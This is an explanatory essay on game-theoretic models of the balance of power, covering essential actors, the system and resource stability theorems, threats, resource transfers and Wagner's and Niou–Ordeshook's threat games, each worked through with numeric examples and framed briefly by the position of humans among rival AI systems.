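# Which actors survive in a balance of power: game-theoretic models and their bearing on humans among AI rivals

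## The question and how to tell who can tip a coalition

In the study of international relations, a balance of power is an arrangement of strength among independent states that keeps any one of them from conquering the rest. Scholars also use the phrase for a theory of conflict, a description of the international system, a goal of statesmen and advice on how to keep the peace. Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (1989) complained in *The Balance of Power*, which applies game theory to the subject, that no concept in the field causes more confusion. Game theorists define the phrase more narrowly, as Van Belle (1998) explains in *Balance of Power and System Stability*. In their models, a balance of power is a distribution of resources under which every actor can guarantee its survival, or both its survival and its present holdings.

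An actor is any independent player that chooses its own allies, such as a state, a faction in a civil war, or an AI system. The actors live in anarchy, which here means only that no outside authority enforces agreements among them. The model in Niou and colleagues' chapter *Basic elements of a model and definitions of stability* has one explicit rule, which is that any player can overcome a weaker one.

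With two actors, that rule leaves little to analyse, since the stronger one wins. With a third, either of the original two may find an ally. Older writers expected help to go to the weaker side. Quincy Wright, quoted in Niou and colleagues' chapter on system stability, wrote in 1942 that a would-be aggressor expects to meet "an invincible combination of the others". George Quester, writing in 1977, thought that uncommitted powers tend to join the losing side so that no victor can absorb the loser and become dominant. But a bystander could instead join the winning side for a share of the spoils, and it is not obvious why a selfish one would do anything else. In *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) asked whether self-interest alone can make anarchy stable, or whether stability needs the restraints that come from trade and shared institutions.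 The answer matters most to weak actors, which would include humans if AI systems came to hold most of the world's power and competed with one another for the rest.

### Resources, coalitions and two kinds of stability

The models measure an actor's power only by its resources. Resources are divisible and transferable, actors want more of them, and the side with more wins a fight. R is the total amount of resources in the system. A winning coalition is a group that holds more than half of R. A minimal winning coalition is one that stops winning if any member leaves.

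An actor is essential if it belongs to at least one minimal winning coalition and inessential if it belongs to none. An actor with more than half of R is predominant and can absorb the rest without help. An actor with exactly half is near-predominant. The others can force a stalemate if they all ally, but any gain by the near-predominant actor makes it predominant.

Niou and colleagues distinguish two kinds of stability. A system has system stability when no actor can be eliminated. It has resource stability when no actor can be made to give anything up, so holdings change only because some economies grow faster than others. Resource stability is the stronger condition. As Van Belle points out, a resource-stable system is frozen, and if no actor loses anything, none is eliminated. System stability does not guarantee resource stability, because states may trade provinces for centuries, some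 growing and some shrinking, while all of them survive.

### Why majorities ought to destroy minorities

The most obvious way to model this in game theory gives a bleak result. In the simple majority game, actors want only resources, and any winning coalition can take everything the others own. A winning coalition is therefore worth R to its members, a losing one is worth nothing, and two sides with exactly half each keep what they have. The game is constant-sum, meaning that the worth of any coalition and the worth of everyone outside it always add up to R, so one side can gain only what the other loses.

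Theorists usually look first for the core of such a game to find which outcomes would last. A division of the total is in the core if no coalition could make all its members better off by acting alone. Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, credits the first explicit definition to the mathematician Donald Gillies and describes the core as the outcomes "from which there is no tendency to move away".

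The simple majority game has no such outcomes. *The Core*, a set of lecture notes by Narahari (2012), gives the smallest case, in which three players divide 300 and any two of them can claim the whole sum. For a division to last, each pair must receive at least 300 between them, or it would break away. The requirements for the three pairs add up to 900 and count every player twice, so the players would need 450 in all, but there is only 300.

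Nothing here depends on there being three players. Take a constant-sum game of any size and suppose that some division is in the core. All the actors other than i must together receive at least what they could win without i, which is R minus whatever i could secure alone. That leaves i with no more than it could secure alone. The same goes for every actor at once. If nobody holds half of R or more, each actor alone can secure nothing, and shares of nothing do not add up to R. So the core is empty. (With a predominant actor there is a core, and in it that actor has everything.)

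Four actors, A, B, C and D, with resources of 81, 80, 60 and 40, show what an empty core means for the actors in a game. The total is 261, so a coalition needs more than 130.5 to win. A and B hold 161 together and could agree to take all 261 and split it evenly, at 130.5 each. But B and C would also win, with 140 together, so before A and B act, C can offer B 140 of the total and keep 121. A would then lose everything, so it can offer C 130 and keep 131. No offer ends the bidding, but in every round D and one other actor lose everything, and nobody ever bids for D. The game doesn't determine which majority will form, but whichever one does will have both the means and a motive to take everything the minority has.

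### Kaplan's warning

The political scientist Morton Kaplan, who drew up rules of conduct for states in a balance-of-power system in the 1950s, gave a reason to doubt this outcome. A weak actor that helps a nearly predominant one destroy a third becomes the next victim.

The arithmetic supports him. Suppose A and C attack B and D and win a total of 120. If they share it equally, A ends up with 141 and C with 120, so A is predominant and can absorb C. To finish level with A, C would have to get 70.5 of the 120 and leave its stronger partner 49.5. The split would have to be exact, because when only two actors are left, any inequality lets the stronger absorb the weaker. The danger is clearest when the strong partner starts with half of all resources. In a system of (50, 30, 20), the actor with 20 may be tempted to help the actor with 50 take resources from the actor with 30. Unless the strong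 partner takes none of the gains, it becomes predominant.

An actor who looks one step ahead may therefore turn down a profitable alliance. The theory of the core allows for this. Narahari, summarising the game theorist Roger Myerson, notes that players may keep a division outside the core, even when some coalition could improve on it, if they fear that later bargaining will leave them worse off than before. The simple majority game has no later bargaining. Its actors receive their payoffs once, and those payoffs don't depend on whether the actors survive afterwards.

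Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, thought this was why cooperative game theory had explained so little about the balance of power. They therefore assumed that national leaders also want to survive, and that this aim tempers their desire for resources. The 1989 book rests on the same premise. Its concluding chapter adopts the view of Kenneth Waltz, the founder of the neorealist school, that states in a crisis put security before power.

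Kaplan's warning explains why an actor might refuse to help, but refusing protects an actor only if someone needed its help. In the example, C can block A's plan by staying out, because A would then have to win over B instead or give up, whereas no one has to change anything if D stays out.

### Testing an actor by hand

Addition is enough to tell whether anyone needs a given actor. The actor is essential if some group of the others loses without it and wins with it. This is equivalent to belonging to a minimal winning coalition. If we start with the coalition that the actor tips and remove, one at a time, any member it can win without, the actor always stays, because the others were already losing without it and removing members can't make them win. The coalition left at the end is minimal and includes the actor.

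For (81, 80, 60, 40) the pairs are enough to settle the matter.

| Pair | Joint resources | More than 130.5? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 161 | Yes |
| A and C | 141 | Yes |
| B and C | 140 | Yes |
| A and D | 121 | No |
| B and D | 120 | No |
| C and D | 100 | No |

Any two of A, B and C form a winning coalition. Every group of three contains one of those pairs, so any winning coalition that includes D would still win without it. Only A, B and C are therefore essential.

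D cannot tip any coalition, partly because it is small and partly because of how the others' resources add up. It could tip a group with more than 90.5 and no more than 130.5 units, but the sums that the other three can make are 60, 80, 81, 140, 141, 161 and 221. If the others stay as they are, D can grow from 40 to 58 without improving its position. At 59 it becomes essential, because B and C, with 140 out of a new total of 280, no longer have a majority without it. A more unequal distribution can also make D essential without D gaining anything. If 30 units move from B to A, the holdings become (111, 50, 60, 40), and A and D together win with 151.

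The same thing happens in (120, 50, 50, 40, 40), where the total is 300 and a coalition needs more than 150. The large actor wins with any one of the others, since even a 40 brings it to 160. The four smaller actors can also win without it, with 180, but they need every member, because losing even a 40 would leave them with 140. All five actors are therefore essential. The two weakest can each tip a coalition with 13 per cent of the total, although D cannot do so with 15 per cent in the running example.

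With three actors, either one is predominant and the other two are inessential, or all three are essential. If nobody has more than half, no actor can win alone, but any two win together whenever the third has less than half. If one actor has exactly half, the other two can only draw against it, but each of them can still win with it. *Essays on Voting Power* (Mayer 2018) gives the example of a company whose three shareholders own 45, 40 and 15 per cent. Any two of them can carry a yes-or-no vote, so the holder of 15 per cent has exactly as much voting power as the holder of 45. It takes at least four actors for one to be inessential when none is predominant, which is why the running example has four.

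### Luxembourg as a dummy player

Voting theorists described the inessential actor long before students of anarchy did. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, observed that a player may belong to no minimal winning coalition. Most later writers call such a voter a "dummy", although the strict term is "null player". Strictly, a dummy is a player who adds to any coalition exactly what that player is worth alone, and in a voting game this definition also includes a dictator.

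The textbook case is Luxembourg in the European Economic Community, which began work in 1958 with six members. In its Council of Ministers, Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could never change the result, because the other countries all had even numbers of votes, so any group of them had an even total. A group with 12 or more votes didn't need Luxembourg, and a group with 10 or fewer could reach only 11 with its help.

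Mayer's *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) shows how much this result depends on the rules. Twelve votes were enough when the treaty required the Council to act on a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive body. Other weighted votes also required the consent of four of the six countries. Germany, France and Italy had 12 votes between them but needed a fourth country, which could be Luxembourg. That was the only coalition Luxembourg could tip, but an actor is essential if it can tip at least one. The result depends just as much on the threshold. If the Council had needed a bare majority of nine votes, which is how the balance-of-power models define winning, Luxembourg could have joined any two of the large countries and raised their eight votes to nine.

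Mayer also questions whether Luxembourg really acted alone. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had a long history of economic union, so he considers what happens if they choose a common position by majority vote among the three and cast their five votes as a bloc. Luxembourg can then decide the bloc's position, and the bloc can decide the outcome when two of the large countries favour a proposal and the third opposes it. Luxembourg's share of power rises from zero to a tenth, equal to that of each of its partners, on the Shapley–Shubik index, which measures how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one when voters join in random order. This requires Belgium and the Netherlands to follow the bloc's decision even when they are outvoted within it. In anarchy nobody can force them to, so the models count each actor separately unless its partners have their own reasons to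 stay.

When Luxembourg was a dummy in some of the Council's votes, it could lose only the vote. In anarchy, no treaty protects an actor whom nobody needs, and according to the theorem of Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, the essential actors are exactly the ones who are safe.

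## The view that only actors who can tip a coalition are safe

Niou and Ordeshook first proved the theorem in 1986 and made it the centre of their 1989 book with Rose. They kept the rule that the stronger side wins, but assumed that leaders consider the future games that would follow from an alliance or a war, and how they would fare in them. They called this their critical assumption. Actors with this foresight heed Kaplan's warning, so none will join an attack that would leave it at the mercy of its own partners.

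### What the actors want and know

The model is static in that resources can change hands but the total, R, never changes. Later chapters of the book let economies grow at different rates. Snyder (1991), discussing the book in the review essay *Alliances, balance, and stability*, notes that "resources" tacitly means military power potential. Every actor knows how much everyone holds, and so knows in advance which coalitions would win.

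The stronger side wins for certain, as before, and loses nothing in the fighting. Coalition members keep their bargain about the spoils, an assumption that Niou and Ordeshook dropped in their 1990 article. But the bargain covers only the current spoils, and a member cannot bind its partners not to attack it later.

Because survival comes first, an actor would rather live on with 10 units than hold 100 today and face elimination tomorrow. It also prefers a gift to a conquest of the same size. Snyder found this second preference puzzling, because war costs nothing in the model and an actor should not care how it makes its gains. He adds that the zero cost is only a simplification and that the results do not depend on it. Any cost of war, however small, would make an actor prefer the gift. The preference matters only when an actor could get the same amount either way, but some actors survive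 only because of such a tie.

Under these assumptions, no actor can safely let another have more than R/2, which is 130.5 of the 261 units in the running example. C would therefore no longer offer B 140 units, because B could then absorb C.

### Threats and viable replies

A threat consists of a winning coalition and a new division of resources in which every member of the coalition gains and someone outside it loses. Suppose A and B threaten to take all of C's 60 units and split them evenly. The holdings would go from (81, 80, 60, 40) to (111, 110, 0, 40).

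A counterthreat is a rival proposal for another winning coalition that includes the target, with a division that gives its members more than they would have if the threat went ahead. C can propose to B that they attack A instead and divide its 81 units, with 35 for B and 46 for C. The result would be (0, 115, 106, 40), and B would prefer 115 to 110.

A counterthreat is viable if the target's new partners have reason to include the target when they carry it out. C's proposal is viable because B is too weak to defeat A without C.

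D can make counterthreats too, but none of them is viable. Suppose that A and B threaten to split D's 40 units, which would leave (101, 100, 60, 0). D can propose that B and C join it in taking A's units, with 30 going to B, 40 to C and 11 to D. B would end up with 110 and C with 100, more than either would have if the threat went ahead. But B and C together hold 140 units, enough to defeat A without D. They could carry out D's plan on their own and keep the extra 11 units, or take D's 40 as well.

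Niou and colleagues took this style of reasoning from cooperative game theory. The most similar concept there is the bargaining set, a solution concept from the 1960s in which players answer objections with counter-objections. System stability means that every actor has a viable reply to every threat to its existence.

### Theorem 1 and the two escapes

Theorem 1 is that a system is stable if and only if every actor in it is essential. An essential actor can escape a threat either by assembling a counter-coalition, as C did with B, or by transferring resources to the largest actor until that actor holds exactly half of the total.

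An essential actor threatened by a winning coalition usually has a counter-coalition available. The target belongs to some minimal winning coalition, K. At least one attacker must be outside K, because if K contained all the attackers, it would win without the target and would not need it. K can therefore take the share that the threat promised to that attacker and use it to give its own members more, including any attackers it has to win over. Those members cannot then drop the target, because K loses without it.

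The argument fails when the threat would already give some attacker exactly half of all resources. Nobody can safely offer that attacker more, but the targets can match the amount by handing over their own resources. The attacker then accepts their offer because it prefers gifts to conquests.

For example, in the system with resources of (120, 50, 50, 40, 40), half the total is 150. Suppose the large actor and one of the 50s agree to eliminate the other three and finish with 150 each. The three targets hold 130, of which the large actor would take 30 and its partner 100. No better offer to either attacker would leave the others safe. But an actor with 40 can give 30 to the large actor, which makes the holdings (150, 50, 50, 40, 10). The large actor then has everything the war would have brought it and no longer needs its partner.

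The weak actor that gave up resources is left with 10 units and is safe. The large actor is now near-predominant, so the other four can hold it to a draw, and none of them will help it grow. The other three cannot attack the weak actor on their own, since their combined 140 units are less than a majority. The weak actor has lost three quarters of its resources, but this counts as survival in the model.

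Any of the three targets could have made the transfer, or all three could have shared it. Once the large actor reaches 150, everyone is safe, including those who gave nothing, so each target would rather that another one gave. Theorem 1 does not determine which of them does, because it requires only that every actor have some way to survive.

A single actor can escape this way only if its own resources and those of the largest actor add up to more than half of R. Otherwise it would run out before the largest actor reached half. An actor that meets this condition is always essential, because it can tip the largest actor into a majority. An essential actor may not meet it, however. In a system of five actors with 60 units each, all five are essential, since any three form a minimal winning coalition. But raising another actor to half would take 90 units, more than any single target has. If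 three of the actors threaten the other two, the two targets can transfer the 90 units together and keep 30 between them, or they can win over one of the attackers and form a majority of their own.

The same holds in general. Suppose the attackers have promised one member exactly half and hold less than half without it. Then that member and the targets hold more than half between them, so the targets can give it enough to reach half and still keep something. If the attackers could win without that member, they would have no reason to promise it so much.

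### Why the fourth actor has no escape

The running example contains three actors with both escapes and one with neither.

| Actor | Partners with whom it makes a majority of two | Transfer that would lift another actor to 130.5 | What it would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (81) | B or C | 50.5 to B | 30.5 |
| B (80) | A or C | 49.5 to A | 30.5 |
| C (60) | A or B | 49.5 to A | 10.5 |
| D (40) | None | 49.5 to A, which is more than it has | Nothing |

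If D gave A everything it had, D would be eliminated and A would hold only 121, which is no more than A could have gained by joining an attack.

Kaplan's warning does not deter A, B and C from attacking D. D cannot tip any coalition, so adding its 40 units to a losing group of the others does not make that group win. Taking some or all of those units as spoils therefore cannot make it win either, and a group that was already winning goes on winning. However the three divide D's resources, the same combinations of A, B and C have a majority as before. If they share the 40 units roughly in proportion to what they hold, for example, they end up with about (96, 94, 71). Any two of them still defeat the third, so each has gained resources and is as safe as it was.

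This argument works for any inessential actor in any system without a predominant actor, and it completes the case for Theorem 1. An essential actor can always find a reply, while the others can consume an inessential one at no risk. If a system contains several inessential actors, the others can remove them one after another without changing who among the rest is essential. Once only the essential actors remain, the system is stable.

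D may still survive by luck. If A and B threaten C first, C may save itself by giving 49.5 units to A, and the holdings become (130.5, 80, 10.5, 40). A is now near-predominant, and D can tip it into a majority, so D is essential and safe without having done anything. But D cannot bring this about, because A and B can just as well threaten D first. C gains if D is removed, so it has no reason to give up units to protect D.

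### Why greater strength never makes an actor less safe

Niou and Ordeshook also proved that any actor weaker than an inessential actor is itself inessential.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that D is inessential but a still weaker actor, E, is essential, so E can turn some losing coalition into a winning one by joining it. If D is not in that coalition, D could join instead of E. The coalition would still win because D is stronger than E, so D would be essential. If D is already in the coalition, suppose E joins and D then leaves. The remaining coalition is weaker than the original, which was losing, so it also loses. The coalition with both D and E therefore needs D to win, which makes D essential. Both cases contradict the assumption that D is inessential, so E cannot be essential.

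The inessential actors in any system are therefore always the weakest ones. In this model, an actor is safe because the others need it, and they need a stronger actor at least as much as a weaker one. The lemma thus implies that being too small to worry anyone does not make an actor safer.

The lemma compares actors within one distribution of resources, but it is also true that an essential actor stays essential if it grows while the others' resources stay the same. An actor is essential exactly when the others could divide into two camps whose strengths differ by no more than the actor's own resources. It could then join the weaker camp and at least match the stronger, or join the stronger and give it a majority. A larger actor can do this when the camps are more unequal. For D, the closest division of the other three is B and C with 140 against A with 81, so D would have to grow to 59 to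 become essential.

An essential actor can become inessential without losing any resources if resources shift among the others so that they can no longer divide evenly enough for it to tip the balance. In (120, 50, 50, 40, 40), each actor with 40 units is safe because the other four can divide into 120 against 140. If each actor with 50 units lost 30 to the largest actor, the largest would hold 180 of the 300 units, enough to defeat all the others combined.

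### Theorem 2 and the price of keeping everything

Under system stability, an actor can still lose heavily, like the one that kept only 10 of its 40 units. Resource stability rules out such losses. By Theorem 2, a system has resource stability if and only if one actor holds exactly half of all resources.

As explained earlier, a near-predominant actor freezes the system. This holds even if an ally offers to do all the taking and leave the large actor's holdings unchanged, because the large actor would gain nothing and so have no reason to join.

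Now suppose that nobody holds half. Three actors with 100 units each are all essential, so all three are safe. But two of them can threaten to divide the third's resources and finish with 150 each. The target can survive by giving one of them 50 units, half of what it has, which leaves (150, 100, 50). If the target had instead turned one attacker against the other, the other attacker would have lost resources. Some actor can always be forced to give up resources until one actor holds half, and then the transfers stop.

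Here, three equal actors are exposed to demands, and the demands end only when one actor is as strong as all the others combined. Many older writers instead associated peace with a rough equality among the powers. This balance is also fragile, because the large actor can take part in new threats if it has one unit less than half, and can absorb everyone if it has one unit more than half.

Niou and colleagues' chapter *Resource stability and the balance of power* explains why they wanted a second condition. System stability settles whether states keep their sovereignty, but quarrels over resources can also upset a system and lead to conflict. The chapter opens with a passage from the political scientist William Riker, who thought that instability in politics, unlike in economics, seemed "inherent and ineradicable". His view fits the empty core of the simple majority game. In their chapter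 on system stability, Niou and colleagues answer that both kinds of stability are possible, as most writers on the balance of power had believed. But resource stability requires one exact number, while system stability holds for a wide range of distributions.

### Snyder's search for a case

Snyder compared the two escapes to a distinction from Stephen Walt's work on how states choose allies. A state that feels threatened can balance, by allying with others against the source of the threat, or bandwagon, by aligning with the threatening state. A counter-coalition is roughly balancing. A transfer to the largest actor looks like bandwagoning for self-protection, or simply like appeasement.

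Balancing is familiar from history, but Snyder could find no example of the transfer, in which others appease an aggressor by giving it half of the power in the system. France surrendered to a much stronger neighbour in 1940, but Snyder argues that this did not bring Germany near to preponderance, and that the surrender of all of Western Europe would not have done so either. The United States, the Soviet Union or both would have had to make concessions before the Western Europeans could save what was left of their territory and sovereignty in the way the model describes.

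He also points to a difference in motive. Governments that appease an aggressor usually hope to moderate its intentions, not to increase its capabilities. In the model, intentions never change. The transfer protects the giver by making the receiver so strong that no one else will dare to help it, and it would be hard to find a statesman who gave up territory for that reason.

The lack of cases is less damaging than it appears, because in the model most actors in most systems do not have enough resources to make the transfer. A single actor can make it only when it and the largest actor together hold more than half of all resources. Among five or six powers of similar size, no single power can. A group of targets might make the transfer jointly, but they would have to agree on who gives up resources. France in 1940 does not contradict the theorem, because the transfer was not available to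 it and surrender did not make it safe. Even so, Snyder's point leaves the transfer without any historical support. Defenders of the theory need to show either that it can do without the transfer, which no state is known to have made, or that the transfer would work if someone tried it.

Theorem 1 needs the transfer to deal with one kind of threat. Without the transfer, an essential actor can still outbid most threats by forming a counter-coalition, but it has no better offer to make when each of two attackers expects to finish with exactly half. This threat is plausible because an even split is the best bargain two attackers could strike. Neither can safely let the other have more than half, and two equal survivors would be safe from each other. The target can also promise one attacker half, but that attacker would then be indifferent between the two plans, and the target's survival would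 depend on which it chose.

It is also unclear whether the transfer would work. Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, credits the idea to the political scientists Emerson Niou and Robert Powell, who suggested it to him independently. Wagner was studying a different game, in which a victim can direct its forces against one of its two attackers while the other takes its resources unopposed. Niou and Powell pointed out that the victim would do better to give the unopposed attacker just enough to reach half. Wagner agreed, provided that the other attacker had no chance to respond.

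Suppose that three actors have 100 units each, A and B attack C, and C offers A 50 units. If the transfer goes through, A holds half of the total and the system is frozen, so B stays at 100 when it had hoped to gain from the war. B would much rather join C against A, and C would rather fight A with B's help than give A half of what it has. If B can offer this before the transfer is complete, C will accept. C may still survive, since it now has an ally, but it would survive because B changed sides, and A would not end up with half of the total. Niou and Ordeshook's result therefore requires transfers that are fast as well as voluntary.

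Transfers must be exact, too. The actor with 40 units in (120, 50, 50, 40, 40) has to give the large actor 30. If it gives 29, the large actor has only 149 and can go on threatening others. If it gives 31, the large actor becomes predominant and can absorb the giver and everyone else. A state that underestimated its rival's strength by less than one per cent could therefore give too much and be destroyed. This makes the assumption of full information matter much more here than it does for a counter-coalition, which can usually tolerate some error.

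### A world without friction

Niou and Ordeshook knew that their actors were far from real governments, and in the work that followed the book they compared their model to the frictionless planes that teachers use to introduce physics. Their main conclusion was that "there exists at least one world, albeit abstract" in which a balance of power ensures the sovereignty of every state. That conclusion was for a version of the model without enforceable agreements, but the defence that the model is a deliberate simplification fits the static version equally well.

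This is a sufficient reply to those who thought that anarchy must always end in conquest, because a single consistent example disproves a claim that something can never happen. Niou and colleagues also made the larger claim that the idea of stability through self-interest has an empirical foundation as well as a theoretical one, and they drew on European diplomacy to support it. The comparison with physics cannot justify that larger claim. Physicists can measure friction, add it back to the equations and show that a small amount barely changes the result, but in the model a small error in a single transfer can change the outcome from survival to elimination. The book does add war costs, geography and unequal growth to the basic model, according to Ordeshook and colleagues' own description, and Snyder considered this gradual relaxing of assumptions a sound method. Each addition still requires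 a separate check that the theorem holds.

The objections to the transfer affect only the protection that Theorem 1 gives to essential actors, so they do not help an inessential actor such as D. D is in danger with or without transfers, because no coalition needs it and the others can divide its resources without weakening their own position. C is better placed, since B needs its help to defeat A. But C's counter-coalition saves it only if B keeps its side of the bargain after A is beaten, which the model has so far assumed.

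## Threats and alliances when no agreement can be enforced

In the running example, C's plan to save itself relies on B keeping a promise to help defeat A, take 35 of A's 81 units and leave the other 46 to C. But once A is losing, B has good reason to take more. If it took 51, it would hold 131 of the 261 units in the system and could absorb C and D. In anarchy nobody can make B stop at 35, so a theorist who assumes that it will stop has implicitly assumed an enforcer.

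Wagner argued that Riker's analysis of coalitions went wrong by relying on the theory of cooperative games, which assumes that coalition members can enforce their agreements. Critics could have blamed Riker's results on his treating politics as zero-sum, with each side's gain equal to the other's loss, or as a game that states play only once, but Wagner blamed neither. Niou and Ordeshook (1990) also dropped the assumption of enforceable agreements in *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*.

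Both studies used a game in extensive form, which is a tree of moves that specifies who chooses at each point, what that actor knows, which options it has, and what everyone receives at the end of each branch. Wagner's game has perfect information, which means each actor knows every earlier choice when its turn comes. Theorists usually solve these games from the end backwards, working out what the last actor to move would do, then what the actor before it would do given that, and so on to the start. Other actors can rely on a promise only if the actor who made it will still want to keep it when the time comes.

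The order of moves also matters because nations play their games in sequence, and the result of one game can change the strategic character of the next. Earlier models had overlooked this, according to the National Science Foundation's summary of the grant that supported Niou and Ordeshook's work. A member may see an alliance with profitable terms quite differently after working out how the target will respond.

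### Wagner's attackers and their victim

In Wagner's game, a victim can resist only one of its two attackers. Actors can redirect their forces, but this takes time.

Suppose that A, B and C start with 100 units each, and that A and B attack C until they have 140 each and C has 20. Whichever attacker takes more than 10 of the last 20 units will hold more than half of the total and can destroy its partner. Neither can safely let the other conquer C, so C survives. Wagner explains that how much C keeps depends on how fast an unopposed attacker absorbs resources compared with how long the others need to retarget theirs. If an attacker can seize 10 units before its partner can retarget its resources, the partners have to stop before they reach 140 each.

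The victim therefore stays independent partly because its enemies distrust each other. Wagner suggested that the quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union over the division of Germany may be an example.

The same reasoning explains two of his more surprising conclusions, that conflict of interest promotes stability and that states may become less safe when they get better at making binding agreements. If A and B could sign an enforceable treaty to finish with 150 each, neither would have to fear the other taking the last few units, and they could divide C completely. The treaty would remove C's only protection, which was A and B's fear of each other.

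Wagner found that constant-sum systems with two to five actors can be stable, in the sense that nobody is eliminated, and that three is, in a well-defined sense, the most stable number. With two actors, both survive only if they are exactly equal. With three, all survive if nobody holds more than half, because any actor who helped eliminate another would be left alone with the remaining rival. With four or five, the others may be able to remove a small actor and still have one another as potential allies, as A, B and C can when they remove D.

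A system can be stable in this sense and still have a great deal of war, since the victim in the example lost 80 of its 100 units. Wagner also found at least one distribution that brings peace in each type of system he studied. The more stable of these peaceful distributions are unequal, and the frozen system with a near-predominant actor shows how inequality can make peace more stable. Wagner distinguished a bipolar from a multipolar type of stable distribution, and thought that each had, to some degree, the properties that earlier writers had claimed for it.

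Three looks like a much worse number of actors if the aim is to avoid war altogether. In the standard bargaining model of war, two fully informed states that can commit themselves always have some agreement that both prefer to fighting. *More Dangerous Than Dyads* (Gallop 2016) shows that this result depends on there being exactly two states. With three, war can be an equilibrium even when all of them are fully informed and can commit themselves. This doesn't contradict Wagner, whose claim about three actors concerns how many of them survive.

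### The threat game

Niou and Ordeshook developed their game in what they called a continuing dialogue with Wagner. Conflict in the game consists mostly of threats, and the target can respond by giving up resources or by turning the threat against one of the attackers. *Less Filling, Tastes Great* (Niou and Ordeshook 1994) sets out the moves for three countries with resources of (120, 100, 80), so half the total is 150.

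1. Chance selects a country to move first. Suppose it is the largest. It can pass, or it can propose to one of the others that they divide everything equally and eliminate the third. The result would be (150, 150, 0) or (150, 0, 150).
2. If the largest passes, the middle country gets a similar choice, and then the smallest.
3. The partner named in the proposal accepts or declines. If it declines, the next country moves.
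4. If the partner accepts, the target has to respond. It can transfer resources to the largest country, which made the threat, or it can make a counterthreat, by offering one of the attackers an equal division at the other's expense.
5. A transfer gives the largest country exactly 150, as much as it would have gained by carrying out the threat. If the middle country was the target, the holdings become (150, 70, 80). If the smallest was the target, they become (150, 100, 50). The largest accepts, because that spares it any cost of fighting.
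6. If the target makes a counterthreat instead, the attacker that receives the offer accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the original threat goes ahead and the target is gone. After an acceptance, the counterthreat replaces the original threat, and its target has the same two options.

The game ends once any country has half of all resources, because the system is then frozen. In this three-country version, every threat and every transfer leaves some country with half, so the game ends as soon as one takes effect. With more countries, or with threats to take smaller amounts, a threat can take effect and still leave every country below half. The new holdings then become the status quo, and the countries can begin again.

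No country in this game has to trust a partner's word for long, because two countries that eliminate the third end up equal. *Less Filling, Tastes Great* states the general principle that any form of cooperation has to be enforced from within the game.

### Why the smallest of three is not the target

Working backwards through these moves shows which threats are worth making. If a target can give resources to either attacker, it will choose the stronger one, which needs less to reach 150.

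Suppose first that the largest and smallest countries threaten the middle one. The middle country can ask the smallest to change sides and split the largest country's resources with it. The smallest refuses because it foresees that the largest would then save itself by giving 50 units to the middle country. That would end the game and leave the smallest with its original 80 units, whereas it could end up with 150 by staying allied with the largest.

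The middle country could also offer to join the largest against the smallest. The largest refuses as well, because it has already been promised 150 units and cannot safely hold more, and a new threat would give the smallest a chance to gain the advantage. The middle country therefore has to give up 30 units.

A threat by the middle and smallest countries against the largest works the same way. The largest cannot tempt the smallest away, because the smallest knows that the middle country would then buy its own safety from the largest. The largest also cannot offer the middle country more than the 150 it already expects. The largest therefore gives 50 to the middle country and keeps 70.

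The two stronger countries do much worse if they combine against the smallest. The smallest can propose to the middle country that they attack the largest instead. The middle country can accept even if it looks ahead, because it is the stronger partner in this new alliance and the largest will give it resources. It gets 150 either way, but it prefers to get it as a gift. The smallest could make an equally attractive offer to the largest, which would then collect 30 from the middle country. Each attacker therefore has to worry that the smallest will turn the other against it.

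| Attackers | Target | Can the target win over an attacker? | Final holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest and smallest | Middle | No | (150, 70, 80) |
| Middle and smallest | Largest | No | (70, 150, 80) |
| Largest and middle | Smallest | Yes, either of them | One of the two above |

A winning coalition is advantaged if its targets cannot tempt any of its members away and so have to give up resources. Here the smallest country forms an advantaged coalition with either of the others, but the two larger countries do not form one with each other, so the smallest is never the target.

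The smallest country's weakness protects it because the ransom never goes to it. Its ally can therefore be confident of collecting the whole ransom, and the smallest country has no better offer to wait for. The two larger countries compete for that ransom, and whichever moves first threatens the other and finishes with 150.

The smallest of the three countries is the only one sure to keep everything it has, although it also gains nothing. This is consistent with the rule that a stronger actor is at least as safe as a weaker one, because all three countries survive in every case.

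It also largely undermines the idea that states naturally ally against the strongest, because the smallest country is as ready to help the largest as to oppose it. Özgüler (2013), in *Conflictual Peacetime International Politics*, observes that the conclusions of Wagner and of Niou and Ordeshook usually differ from Waltz's claim that balances of power tend to form whatever states intend. He adds that Robert Powell, who used a different approach to study alignment among three states in 1999, also found no general tendency to balance.

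### Five actors and two threats

More actors make it harder for a target to transfer enough resources, because lifting an attacker to half the total may take more than the target owns. Suppose five actors, V, W, X, Y and Z, have resources of (100, 80, 60, 40, 20). The total is again 300, so half is 150. The minimal winning coalitions are V with W; V with X; V with Y and Z; W with X and Y; and W with X and Z. Each actor belongs to at least one, so all five are essential, including Z, which has a fifteenth of the resources.

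Suppose that the two strongest, V and W, threaten to divide Z's 20 units equally. The holdings would become (110, 90, 60, 40, 0). Z cannot protect itself by giving units to V, since V would need 50 to reach half and Z has only 20. But Z can make a counterthreat with W and X. The three together hold 160 units, enough to defeat V, while W and X alone hold 140, which is too few. Z proposes that they take V's 100 units and give 70 to W, 20 to X and 10 to Z, which would make the holdings (0, 150, 80, 40, 30).

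W accepts because 150 is far better than 90. X accepts too, because it stands to gain 20 units. If V instead gives up resources to avoid the attack, X will be no worse off, since W will then hold half and nobody will be able to threaten anyone.

V now needs a way out. It could try to win over X, but X expects that W would respond by paying V 50 units, which would leave X with only the 60 it started with. V could ask Y and Z to join an attack on W, but Z would be giving up a promised gain for nothing, because W would again respond by paying V. And W already has the prospect of half the total. V therefore has to give W 70 units, which makes the final holdings (30, 150, 60, 40, 20). V set out to take 10 units from the weakest actor and lost 70 to its own partner, so it would have done better not to make the threat.

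Suppose that W, X and Y, who together hold 180 units, threaten V. They propose to divide V's 100 units so that W gets 70 and X and Y get 15 each. The resulting distribution would be (0, 150, 75, 55, 20).

In the static theory, V could easily reply by inviting X to join it against W and divide W's 80 units, taking, say, 30 for itself and giving X 50. X would then have 110 units instead of 75, and V and X need each other to defeat W, so this is a viable counterthreat by the earlier definition.

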